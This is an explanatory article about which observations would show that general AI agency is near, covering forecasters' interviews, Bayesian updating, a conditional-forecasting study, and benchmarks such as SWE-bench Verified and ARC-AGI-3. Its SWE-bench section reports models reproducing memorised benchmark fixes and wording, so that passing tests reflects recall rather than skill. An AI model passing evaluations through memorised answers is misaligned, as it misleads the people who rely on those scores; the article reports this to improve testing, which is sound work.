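# Which signs would show that general AI agency is close: unfamiliar games, long tasks and company revenue as forecasting evidence

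## What are forecasters looking for, and who proposed these indicators?

In artificial intelligence (AI), general agency is the ability to pursue a goal through many steps in an unfamiliar setting, adapting the plan as things change. Almost every adult has it. A new employee who has never seen the firm's software works out how to use it, does the job and notices when something has gone wrong. The AI systems of the mid-2020s could write fluent prose and solve hard mathematics problems but showed much less of this ability, and forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will match people at it. Some forecasters have said in advance what would change their minds, such as an AI finishing a newly released video game or AI companies earning several times what forecasters thought likely. Such an observation is an indicator, a result that is more likely if a stated hypothesis about AI is true than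 if it is false.

New AI abilities have tended to arrive in jumps. A capability unlock is the point at which AI systems become broadly competent in an ability they lacked, such as fluent language or multi-step reasoning. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Ege Erdil (2025) shows how easily forecasters who extrapolate from present abilities can miss the next one. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in the field, reprints a 2016 table by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do. The table does not include question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics, which dominated discussion by 2025.

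### Agency, remote work and growth

Forecasts of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) often conflate three things: systems with general agency, systems able to do every job a person could do remotely, and economic growth far faster than today's. Agency is a property of a system that researchers can test for. Automating all remote work requires agency and any other abilities those jobs demand. Growth also depends on supply chains, complementary inventions and demand.

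Even one forecaster's dates can be far apart. Erdil and Matthew Barnett compared their timelines in an Epoch AI podcast released on 28 March 2025, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* Barnett thought he might have the shortest timelines at the institute, and Erdil had the longest. Erdil's median, the date by which he gave the event a 50 percent chance, was about 35 years away for economic growth above 5 percent a year over a couple of consecutive years. Barnett's was 10 to 15 years away. For growth of 30 percent, Barnett said 20 years or slightly more, because he was only 70 to 80 percent sure that even a cheap AI as good as humans at everything would produce it. For AI able to do any job that people could in principle do remotely, Erdil said perhaps 30 years. A month later, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave about 20 years for the full automation of remote work,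 with a 30 percent chance that it would come within ten, so he evidently holds these numbers loosely.

Forecast dates also depend on how the target is worded. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked in April 2025 when an AI would be able to replace a remote worker, Erdil said around 2045, specifying that he meant "literally everything" people can do remotely. His fellow guest Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, first asked whether Patel meant everything or most things. For everything, he would take about five years, or 20 percent, off Erdil's figure. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, a 2026 comparison of prominent forecasters, sets its target as "most purely cognitive labor" and notes that this definition is a stretch for some of the people on its chart.

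### What Besiroglu and Erdil asked to see

No trend line measures any of this directly. Erdil points out that no benchmark captures the ability to automate remote work, and that extrapolating the slow change in labour's share of the US economy would give a date a century or more away. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) likewise calls building ever more complex benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to anticipate job automation. Forecasters can at least say which individual observations would matter.

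Patel asked his guests what they would need to see over the next few years to conclude that they had been wrong and that the last unlock had already happened. Besiroglu, who answered first, wanted a system that could work with very long contexts, make meaningful use of images and other inputs besides text, and combine both with reasoning and action over a long period. It would have to do this broadly, beyond a few specific software environments. He said it would be "a substantial update" if a model could download an arbitrary game from Steam, an online shop for PC games, and play it to the end, passing the milestones that humans find challenging. The game might have come out after the model's training data ends, so that the model had seen no tutorials or discussion of earlier versions.

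Each condition rules out an easier explanation of success. If walkthroughs exist, a model may be recalling the route. If developers can train a system on one game for years, it may become superb at that game and nothing else, which is how Erdil, in the same conversation, discounted AI victories at StarCraft. Playing to the end matters because Besiroglu wanted to test a long stretch of action. Most games, Erdil added, are not very difficult for a human, so a model that fails at them lacks an ability most people have.

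Besiroglu's other sign was revenue. Patel suggested $100 billion for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Besiroglu already gave that about a 40 percent chance, so it would not change his view much, but $500 billion would change it "quite a lot". Erdil was less convinced that revenue is evidence of transformation, remarking that people pay trillions of dollars for oil.

Erdil had already ranked the two kinds of evidence in his March discussion with Barnett. He had found revenue the most informative development of the past year, since it had grown faster than he expected in a 2023 dialogue with the forecasters Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo. Sudden competence at Pokémon games whose walkthroughs the model did not know would change his views even more. He was bothered that Anthropic's model Claude did not act on what it knew when playing *Pokémon Red*. It needed something like 72 hours to get out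 of a cave called Mount Moon, although the internet is full of guides to the game and Claude could have given good directions to a human player stuck there. He said models that took a wrong door in such games often concluded that the game was broken.

In January 2025, the writer Steve Newman proposed a broader checklist. He sketched a slow scenario, in which AI has no earth-shaking effect by 2035, and a fast one, in which AI able to replace people in more than 95 percent of economic activity could arrive around the end of 2028 at the earliest. In the fast scenario, he expected progress in reasoning to spread to tasks without clear right answers, agents to keep to a plan for hours, users to hand over longer and longer tasks, and at least one fundamentally new technique to appear each year. Major progress would be visible on many of these signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. Each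 sign is less demanding than playing an unseen game, and several could appear for reasons unrelated to agency, but Newman relied on them arriving together.

Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett all moved to Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, Fortune reported when Besiroglu announced the company. Patel has disclosed that he invested in it. Predicting long timelines would not obviously help such a firm promote itself.

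### How many unlocks are left?

Besiroglu based his answer on a rough count. He told Patel that AI had gone through about three unlocks in the ten years or so before 2025: complex games such as Go and Dota between 2015 and 2020, then sophisticated language, then abstract reasoning with coding and mathematics. Over the same period, the computing power used to train the largest models grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). That is about one unlock every three years, or one for every three orders of magnitude of compute.

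The two rates give very different forecasts. At the calendar rate, three more unlocks would take about nine years. But developers achieved that rate by increasing compute extremely fast, and Besiroglu thought that only three or four more orders of magnitude were available before data centres, power plants and chip factories began to absorb a sizeable share of world output. At three orders per unlock, that is enough for roughly one more. He listed three capabilities that might still be missing: coherence over very long horizons, agency and autonomy, and full understanding of images and other non-text inputs.

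This estimate is fragile because it rests on three events, and that number depends on how abilities are grouped. If coding and mathematics count as separate unlocks, the estimate falls to about two and a half orders of magnitude per unlock. It also doesn't help predict which ability will come next.

Barnett had put a more optimistic case to Erdil. AI had acquired game playing in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, and mathematics and reasoning in the mid-2020s, so perhaps only agency and one or two other abilities, such as vision or robotics, were left. If so, he asked how anyone could be confident that these would remain out of reach as compute expanded. Erdil gave the same answer about compute as Besiroglu, but he mainly objected to the idea that so few abilities were missing. He said that people could equally have claimed in 2010 that only one or two things remained. People had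 once thought the decisive obstacle was simple physical common sense, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun liked to test with questions about objects placed on other objects. Models became good at such questions, but the economy did not transform. Other deficiencies, which nobody had noticed while the models were worse at everything, became the new obstacle. Erdil accepted Barnett's reply that abilities may be worth little until they are all present, so a modest economic effect so far does not prove that many are missing.

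Erdil also gave an example of why "agency" may be more than a long memory. Colin Fraser, who posts online about the limits of language models, gave models a set of ten files, one of which contained a password worth $3. Opening a file cost $1. Finding the password takes about five attempts on average, so a sensible player declines to start. The models usually started opening files and lost money. Because models usually fail at this even though the task is short, Erdil counts coherence over long contexts and competent action as separate abilities. He expected another capability unlock before 2030 and guessed it would be long context or vision, and probably not agency.

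Erdil has no trend to extend, so he starts from the human brain as proof that human-level AI is possible. Developers can already match his estimates of the brain's computing power and lifetime training, so what remains is to find an equally good algorithm. He assumes that the total computation needed to find one lies between what the field has already used and a physical ceiling on what evolution could have used. The lower bound is probably 10^26 to 10^30 operations, and the upper bound is 10^45. He spreads the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude in between. A thousandfold increase in total computation by 2030 would cover three of roughly fifteen orders, which gives about a 20 percent chance of human-level AI by then. He halves this to 10 percent to allow for doubts about the model. But developers can also make up for a worse algorithm with more compute, so he thinks the true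 probability is significantly higher than 10 percent, though he cannot say by how much. The calculation uses almost no information about how actual systems perform, except that they have not reached human level yet, so a clear result on agency would give him better evidence.

### Why success at mathematics counts for little

Erdil and Besiroglu were unmoved by the achievements that impressed most observers in early 2025 because of Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers easily reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests but struggle to match a one-year-old at perception and movement. His explanation was that perception and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent.

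*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) adds a way to recognise tasks that are hard for machines. If natural selection has strongly favoured a skill for a long time, people should differ little in it, as they differ little in the energy efficiency of their metabolism. They then judge the skill easy because nobody stands out. Chess ability, by contrast, varies widely. Erdil told Barnett that taking a program from the level of a middling club player to that of a world champion took roughly a 100,000-fold increase in compute. A wide human range suggests that evolution has not optimised the skill and that machines can overtake people at it. Erdil therefore expected AI to master the abstract parts of research and software engineering early, so success at them is weak evidence about when it will master other tasks.

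Moravec's argument is less secure for agency than for walking, and Patel and Erdil debated this without being able to settle the point. Patel objected that long-term planning is what separates humans from other animals, so it must have evolved recently, and by Moravec's logic machines should acquire it quickly. Erdil answered that animals already pursue long-term goals, and that humans pulled ahead through language and culture, which gave them far better material to learn from.

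Normal Tech's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* goes further and rejects the paradox. It argues that nobody has tested the paradox, which looks true only because of the tasks researchers choose to discuss. Thousands of tasks are easy for both people and machines, and others, such as predicting stock prices, are hard for both, but these get little attention. Computer vision was a standard example of a problem that is hard for AI until deep learning transformed the field around 2012. This is a good objection to using the paradox to predict when AI will gain particular abilities. It is a weaker objection to a narrower claim that Erdil and Besiroglu also make, that skill at competition problems is less closely linked to engineering ability in AI than in humans. They noted that OpenAI's o3-mini led at competitive programming in early 2025 while programmers preferred Claude for practical work.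 A forecaster can conclude from this that agency needs its own test, without relying on the paradox's evolutionary explanation.

### The case that only small fixes remain

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, named the opposing view in June 2024. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he argued that models already had most of the raw ability and that developers were holding it back in obvious ways. He called removing such a handicap "unhobbling", which often cost a small fraction of what the original training did. For example, letting a model write out its steps before answering improved its results on mathematics and reasoning problems more than a tenfold increase in compute would. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the same underlying GPT-4 scored 5 percent on METR's agent tasks, 20 percent with the further training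 it had at release, and nearly 40 percent with later training and better tools and surrounding software.

Aschenbrenner thought three more such changes would turn a chatbot into a remote worker. The model would need the background a new employee picks up in the first month, perhaps through a very long context. It would need to think productively for millions of tokens (word fragments) instead of hundreds, which he equated with months of human work instead of minutes. It would also need to use a computer as people do. He expected such a worker by 2027, though he said progress might stop at expert chatbots.

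Patel pressed this case on his guests: if teaching a model to reason had taken about 1 percent of its total compute, why should agency take more? Besiroglu replied that the last step looks easy only because the earlier ones are done. Nobody could have built a reasoning model in 2015, because the enormous base model it draws on did not exist, and agency too may look simple a few years after somebody achieves it. One could also have called AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, a small general intelligence that just needed its limitations removed, and Erdil recalled that attempts to apply its method to mathematics had not worked well. Patel answered that language models are a far broader foundation than AlphaZero ever was, and that is hard to deny.

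The side that thinks only small fixes remain expects models to become competent at unfamiliar games soon after they become competent at coding. The other side thinks agency is a separate ability, so models could become superb programmers and still get lost in a cave in a new game.

Events since then have favoured the unhobbling view in software. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July 2026, describes how programmers found in December 2025 that they could leave AI agents alone with sizeable projects. As far as he could tell, nobody had made any progress on the supposed missing pieces, such as learning continually from experience. He attributes the change to more data, compute and reinforcement learning (training by reward for success), which made errors rare enough for agents to complete long chains of steps. But reinforcement learning works best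 in software, where a computer can most easily check whether an attempt has worked. Wiblin still thinks AI may mostly lack the ability to generalise far beyond its training data.

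## What makes an observation strong evidence?

An observation is strong evidence for a hypothesis if it is much more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. We can illustrate this with Besiroglu's unseen video game and some invented numbers. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an agency unlock has occurred, meaning that AI systems are now broadly competent at pursuing goals in unfamiliar settings. If it has, she thinks a leading model would have an 80 percent chance of finishing a newly released game. If it hasn't, she puts the chance at 10 percent, because the game might be easy or the model might get lucky.

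The likelihood ratio is the probability of success if the unlock has occurred divided by the probability of success if it has not. Here it is 80/10, or 8. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A probability of 10 percent equals odds of 1 to 9. Success multiplies the odds by 8, giving 8 to 9, a probability of 8/17, or 47 percent. Failure multiplies the original odds by 20/90, because its probability is 20 percent if the unlock has occurred and 90 percent if it has not. The odds then fall to 2 to 81, a probability of 2.4 percent.

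Even a ratio of 8 leaves the forecaster just short of even odds, because her initial probability was so low. A second success with the same ratio would raise her probability to 88 percent if it were independent of the first, but successes by one model on two similar games are rarely independent.

Success would raise her probability by 37 points and failure would lower it by less than 8, but failure is far more likely. She gives success a probability of only 17 percent (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1). Weighting each updated probability by the chance of that result gives 0.17 × 47.1 + 0.83 × 2.4, which equals her original 10 percent, so the test isn't biased towards the hypothesis.

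A forecaster's probability after seeing the evidence, averaged over everything she might see, must equal her probability now. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. If she expects to be more confident next year, she should be more confident already. Yudkowsky's example of breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people accused of witchcraft. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they concluded that the devil had detained her. A forecaster who would treat an AI finishing an unfamiliar game as a sign of agency must also count a failure as evidence against it, even if only slightly.

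### Should forecasters "update all the way"?

In their 2025 discussion, Erdil and Barnett argued about popular advice that resembles this rule. Since November 2023, Erdil had cut his median for AI able to do any remote job from 40 years to about 30, after being too pessimistic about both mathematics and revenue. Barnett said that if all of Erdil's revisions had shortened his timelines, the pattern was predictable, and perhaps he should "just update all the way". Erdil replied that he was not sure he had updated enough times to suspect a bias.

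Conservation of expected evidence limits what a forecaster can expect of her future changes, but it allows a run of past changes in one direction. In the game example, her probability after the test averages 38 percent if the unlock has occurred and 7 percent if it has not. Someone who knew the truth could predict which way she would probably move, but she cannot. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* gives a symmetrical example, in which two rival models each start at 50 percent and the true one rises to 60 percent on average. *What's BLUF?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the case of an unusually effective vaccine. The first estimate of its effectiveness will be too low, and study after study should raise it. Those increases are correct updating, since nobody knows at the start that the vaccine is unusually effective.

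A run of changes is still evidence about the forecaster's method, and we can measure its strength with the same odds formula. Suppose an unbiased method is equally likely to shorten or lengthen her timeline at each change, while an overly cautious one shortens it 80 percent of the time. Each shortening then has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 in favour of bias. Three in a row give a combined ratio of about 4, and five give about 10. Erdil's reply was reasonable after two or three surprises and would be weaker after several more, provided they were separate surprises and not repeated reports of the same development.

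A predictable drift in a median date can also be harmless, because the rule applies to means. If a forecaster gives an event a 60 percent chance of happening in 2030 and a 40 percent chance of happening in 2050, her median is 2030 and her mean is 2038. If she will soon learn which date is right, both will move to that date, so on average her median will rise to 2038 and her mean will not change.

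The advice also leaves unclear how far to update. Erdil put Kokotajlo's timelines at roughly a tenth of his own, with Barnett's in between, and Barnett suggested that updating all the way might mean joining him. It makes more sense to correct the assumption behind the errors. Erdil had expected revenue growth to slow considerably as AI companies got bigger, and it slowed less than he thought. He can work out what that implies for his own timeline without adopting somebody else's date.

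### Expected events can't change much

There is a limit to how much any event can raise a probability. Call the hypothesis H and the event E. The probability of H once E has happened is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of E. Both can't be true unless H is, so the probability of both is at most the probability of H. Therefore:

P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

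Besiroglu, for example, gave OpenAI a 40 percent chance of reaching $100 billion in revenue, so reaching it could multiply his probability for any hypothesis by at most 2.5 (1 divided by 0.4). That could raise a 10 percent credence in an agency unlock to 25 percent, or a 2 percent credence to 5 percent. The multiplier would be 2.5 only if the unlock made $100 billion certain, and 2 if the unlock made it 80 percent likely. He was therefore right to expect only a modest update.

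Neither Patel nor Besiroglu attached a date to the $100 billion figure in their conversation. The deadline matters because it affects how likely the figure is to be reached, which limits how much reaching it could raise a credence. For someone who gives it a 10 percent chance by a near date, reaching it could multiply a credence by at most ten, compared with 1.1 for someone who gives it a 90 percent chance by a distant date.

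Patel also asked how much it would matter if AI could book a flight by the end of 2026. Erdil said this would probably happen by the end of 2025. If "probably" meant 80 percent, seeing AI do it could multiply his probability for any other claim by at most 1.25. He added that nobody has a job that consists of booking flights, so he thought the task was only weakly connected to replacing workers.

How much someone can learn from an observation depends on what they expected. In 2023 Erdil thought that leading AI companies might have annual revenue of $30 billion or $100 billion in ten years. By March 2025 he found OpenAI's own forecast of $100 billion by 2029 plausible. He learned something from that growth that an optimist who had predicted it could not have. But an observation can be surprising without being evidence about AI, as ten heads in a row from a fair coin would be.

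### What makes a good test?

A designer can strengthen a test by making success less likely for systems that lack the ability. Having walkthroughs of the game in the training data, for example, would weaken the test. It might raise the chance of success without the ability from 10 to 40 percent, so that systems with the ability would be only twice as likely to succeed as those without it, instead of 8 times as likely.

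Finishing a whole task is stronger evidence than finishing part of it, because a model is less likely to get lucky at every step. Suppose a game has five chapters, and a model with general agency passes each one 95 percent of the time, while a model without it passes each one half the time. The model with general agency is only 1.9 times as likely to pass a given chapter, but about 25 times as likely to pass all five if the chapters are independent. Chapters in a real game are not independent, since one trick may work throughout, so the true ratio would be lower.

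Forecasters should also fix the threshold in advance by writing down the game, the number of attempts and the help allowed. If they watch ten games and later choose one that a model happened to finish, they need to consider the probability of at least one success. With a 10 percent chance of success in each game, that probability is 65 percent even without an unlock, and the ratio falls from 8 to about 1.5.

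It is harder to foresee how a result could come about without the ability it is meant to show. *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 book credited to a program called Racter, attracted attention mainly because a computer had written it, so its publication was poor evidence that programs could write well. Erdil raised a related problem with tests of AI research. Their designers need compact tasks with clear scores, while actual researchers face large codebases and vague instructions. A high score on these tests, as in competitive programming, is weaker evidence of wider ability in an AI than in a person.

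The table shows how changing the invented probabilities affects the result, starting each time from 10 percent.

| Test | Success if the unlock has occurred | Success if it has not | Likelihood ratio of success | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen game | 80% | 10% | 8 | 47% | 2.4% |
| Same game, with walkthroughs in the training data | 80% | 40% | 2 | 18% | 3.6% |
| Same game, with a scorer that rejects half of all successes by able models | 40% | 10% | 4 | 31% | 6.9% |
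| A very hard game | 20% | 1% | 20 | 69% | 8.2% |

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that a real benchmark can suffer from both training exposure and faulty grading. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a description of a bug from one of 12 public Python projects, along with the code from before the bug was fixed. The model writes its own fix, and hidden tests check that it works and breaks nothing else. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three per problem, and kept 500 for a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress in coding.

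By February 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were responsible for the slow progress, OpenAI audited 138 problems, 27.6 percent of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of the audited problems.

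In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. One problem involved changing a diagram tool, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description, so a programmer who fixed the fault but chose another name would fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that nobody had requested. For example, one description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a repair that fixed three.

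These faults cause able models to fail. OpenAI also found evidence of training exposure, which helps less able models succeed. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original human fix or exact wording from the description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

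The two defects also interact, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the arbitrary name that a bad test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning recalled when the project had introduced an option that the tests required but the description did not mention. Success on such a problem is better evidence of memory than of skill. About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. A model without inside knowledge that failed all of these and solved the rest would score about 84 percent, so the last few points on this benchmark are weak evidence of ability.

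The 59.4 percent does not apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI chose ones that a model often failed, and those are more likely to be faulty. The audit also proves that exposure happened, but it did not measure how many points exposure added. OpenAI concluded that test designers should be very careful with public material and that automatic graders should accept any correct solution without rewarding shortcuts. It recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, because it had found fewer and milder cases of exposure there. The best models' scores on that benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Pro too.

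A newly released game largely avoids both defects, because it was not in the model's training data and it is usually obvious whether a player has reached the ending.

### Choosing questions before the answers are known

The very hard game in the table has the highest likelihood ratio, but it would be a poor choice for a forecaster who could follow only one test. She gives success a 2.9 percent chance, and a failure would barely change her forecast. A useful test needs a reasonable chance of producing a result that would change it substantially.

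At the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, scored questions in this way. A conditional tree is a simple diagram of events, with estimates of how much each would change the probability of a final outcome. The researchers call that outcome U and an earlier event that might change the forecast c. Their "value of information" is the average distance between the forecaster's present probability of U and her revised one:

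VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a revised probability q and an original probability p, it equals q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). The researchers then divide the value of information by its maximum, which is the value of a question that would settle U completely. The result is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that she expects the answer to remove. In the invented examples, the ordinary unseen game scores 35 percent and the very hard game about 9 percent.

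Their study's ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction before 2100. Between May 2022 and October 2023 they interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records). Each interviewee named events that were at least 10 percent likely and would greatly change their estimate. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions, then cut these to a shortlist, mainly by quick judgements. Eight superforecasters who thought extinction unlikely then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and eleven experts who were more worried each answered a few.

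For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times more informative than the popular ones (p = .025). Among later questions they were eleven times more informative, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). The sites' users mostly pick questions they find interesting in themselves, so it's not surprising that a deliberate search for informative questions did better.

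Even so, the scores were low. The answer to the superforecasters' best question, about AI causing more than a million deaths followed by an ineffective response, would remove 6.3 percent of their uncertainty. Their third-best question, on whether revenue from deep learning would at least double every two years until 2030, scored 1.7 percent with them and 0.6 percent with the experts. The groups disagreed more about the value of a question on AI systems buying goods on their own, which is perhaps the closest to agency. The superforecasters scored it at 0.02 percent and the experts at nearly 1 percent.

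There were so few respondents that one answer could decide a ranking. The superforecasters' top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut many people out of things such as voting, banking or travel. It ranked first because one person, who gave the event a 0.5 percent chance, would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. That estimate would be a hundred times higher, but still only half of the 20 percent maximum set by P(H)/P(E). The other respondents, on average, did not change their estimates. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant in either group.

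Many of the superforecasters at first gave answers that broke the limit, implying that the event and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone. The survey software checked for this and asked them to revise. Their final answers were consistent but may still be inaccurate, and researchers know little about how well people make conditional forecasts. The scores also measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they would or should. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking the participants again once the 2030 questions have resolved. We can't assume that the extinction scores apply to general agency, since a question that is informative about extinction may be nearly useless for forecasting general agency.

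## Can AI learn small games that come without instructions?

Besiroglu asked for an AI that could finish a commercial game it had never read about. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released a much smaller version of that test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 short puzzle games with no instructions, and the Foundation keeps most of them secret. At first the best model scored 0.5 percent. Within eight months a model had scored 100 percent, but only with software that keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

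The test follows from Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which proposed judging a system by how efficiently it learns new skills instead of how well it performs a particular task. On this view, a program that needs millions of games to learn chess is a poor learner, even if it then beats everyone. The Foundation accordingly defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

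In the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks, the test-taker saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to work out the rule that turned one into the other. Models without step-by-step reasoning did badly on the first version for years. OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models then raised the scores in late 2024. ARC Prize regards this as proof that its tests can detect a new ability as it arrives, but this is only one case, and ARC Prize is judging its own test. The grid puzzles also gave the test-taker all the information at once. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to find information by acting, work out the goal and change plans when something unexpected happens, which is close to general agency on a small scale.

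### What the player sees and does

The Foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each game draws its controls from the same set: five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

Nobody tells the player what the controls do or what counts as winning. An AI model learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game, that it should try to win and how to reply. The designers banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They allowed only very basic ideas, such as objects persisting, things falling and bouncing, and some objects pursuing goals.

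Each game is a series of levels. The first serves as a tutorial and is easy enough that random play sometimes beats it. Later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones, and the designers rejected games that only repeated one idea on a larger scale. They also checked that a million random moves would not beat any level after the first.

Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. It reserves the last 55 for its annual competition. The private games are harder and include many mechanics deliberately left out of the public ones, so practising on the public set gives limited help.

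To calibrate the games, the Foundation paid members of the public $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session in San Francisco, plus $5 for every game they solved. Ten people attempted each game once, for up to 30 minutes, and successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes. A game qualified if at least two of the ten finished every level. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, and a typical person might well fail several.

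### How the score is computed

The score depends on how many actions the AI takes compared with people. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed it. The AI's score on the level is the baseline divided by the AI's own count, with the result squared. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 percent, so blind trial and error scores very low. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. Levels the AI does not finish score zero, and ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions.

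Here is an invented game in which the AI completes three levels out of five.

| Level | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 75 | 0.16 | 3 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 40 | stopped at 200 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | not reached | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1.98. Dividing that by the total weight of 15 gives a score of 13.2 percent for the game. The benchmark score is the average over all games. Someone who completed the same three levels at the baseline rate would get 40 percent, so an AI can make a fair amount of progress and still get a low score. An AI can earn a little extra for beating the baseline on a level, but its score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it has completed.

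Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can compute for any length of time between moves, so the score measures how little experience it needs but not how much computation it uses.

ARC Prize first compared models with the second-best of the ten human players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained at the launch. In April it switched to the middle player, an easier baseline that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.25 to 0.50 percent and made it the best of the models tested at release. The change hardly matters for scores that low, but it makes human parity easier for later models to reach.

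### From half a percent to 62.7 percent

Scores rose slowly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. In his newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto wrote that Opus 4.8 reached 1.5 percent and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol set the next record, 7.8 percent, in early July. He remarked that if the trend continued, the benchmark would be out of use by the end of the year.

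ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.16 percent on 24 July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September under the same basic conditions. Astra worked out the rules of each game and kept notes in its own shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records where the player is and what it is carrying.

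By early December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score under those conditions, 81.2 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news article on the Foundation's annual results.

### Why Astra also scored 99.9 percent

ARC Prize published a second score for Astra on the same day. The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that feeds a model observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The Standard harness is deliberately minimal and the same for every company. It carries the model's visible reply forward to the next turn but discards its private reasoning, so the model has to write down anything it will need later.

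The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer offers customers. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the older parts of a long session (compaction). It supplies no information about the games. With this harness, Astra scored 99.9 percent.

Astra's score depended far more on whether the harness kept its reasoning than on how much reasoning it did. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness. The Standard results were also erratic, with Astra scoring 35.2 percent at "none" but only 17.5 percent at "low". Perhaps a model that does no private reasoning puts more of its working into the visible reply, which the Standard harness preserves.

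ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of harnesses. Before the launch, it had researchers build harnesses for three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. With one from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another game. People had built their own strategies into the harnesses, and those strategies did not transfer.

OpenAI argued in July that its memory features were a different matter. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) shows GPT-5.6 Sol finishing all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI measured Sol's score at 38.3 percent with retained reasoning and compaction, compared with 7.8 percent on the leaderboard. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that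 Chollet largely accepted the argument. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost.

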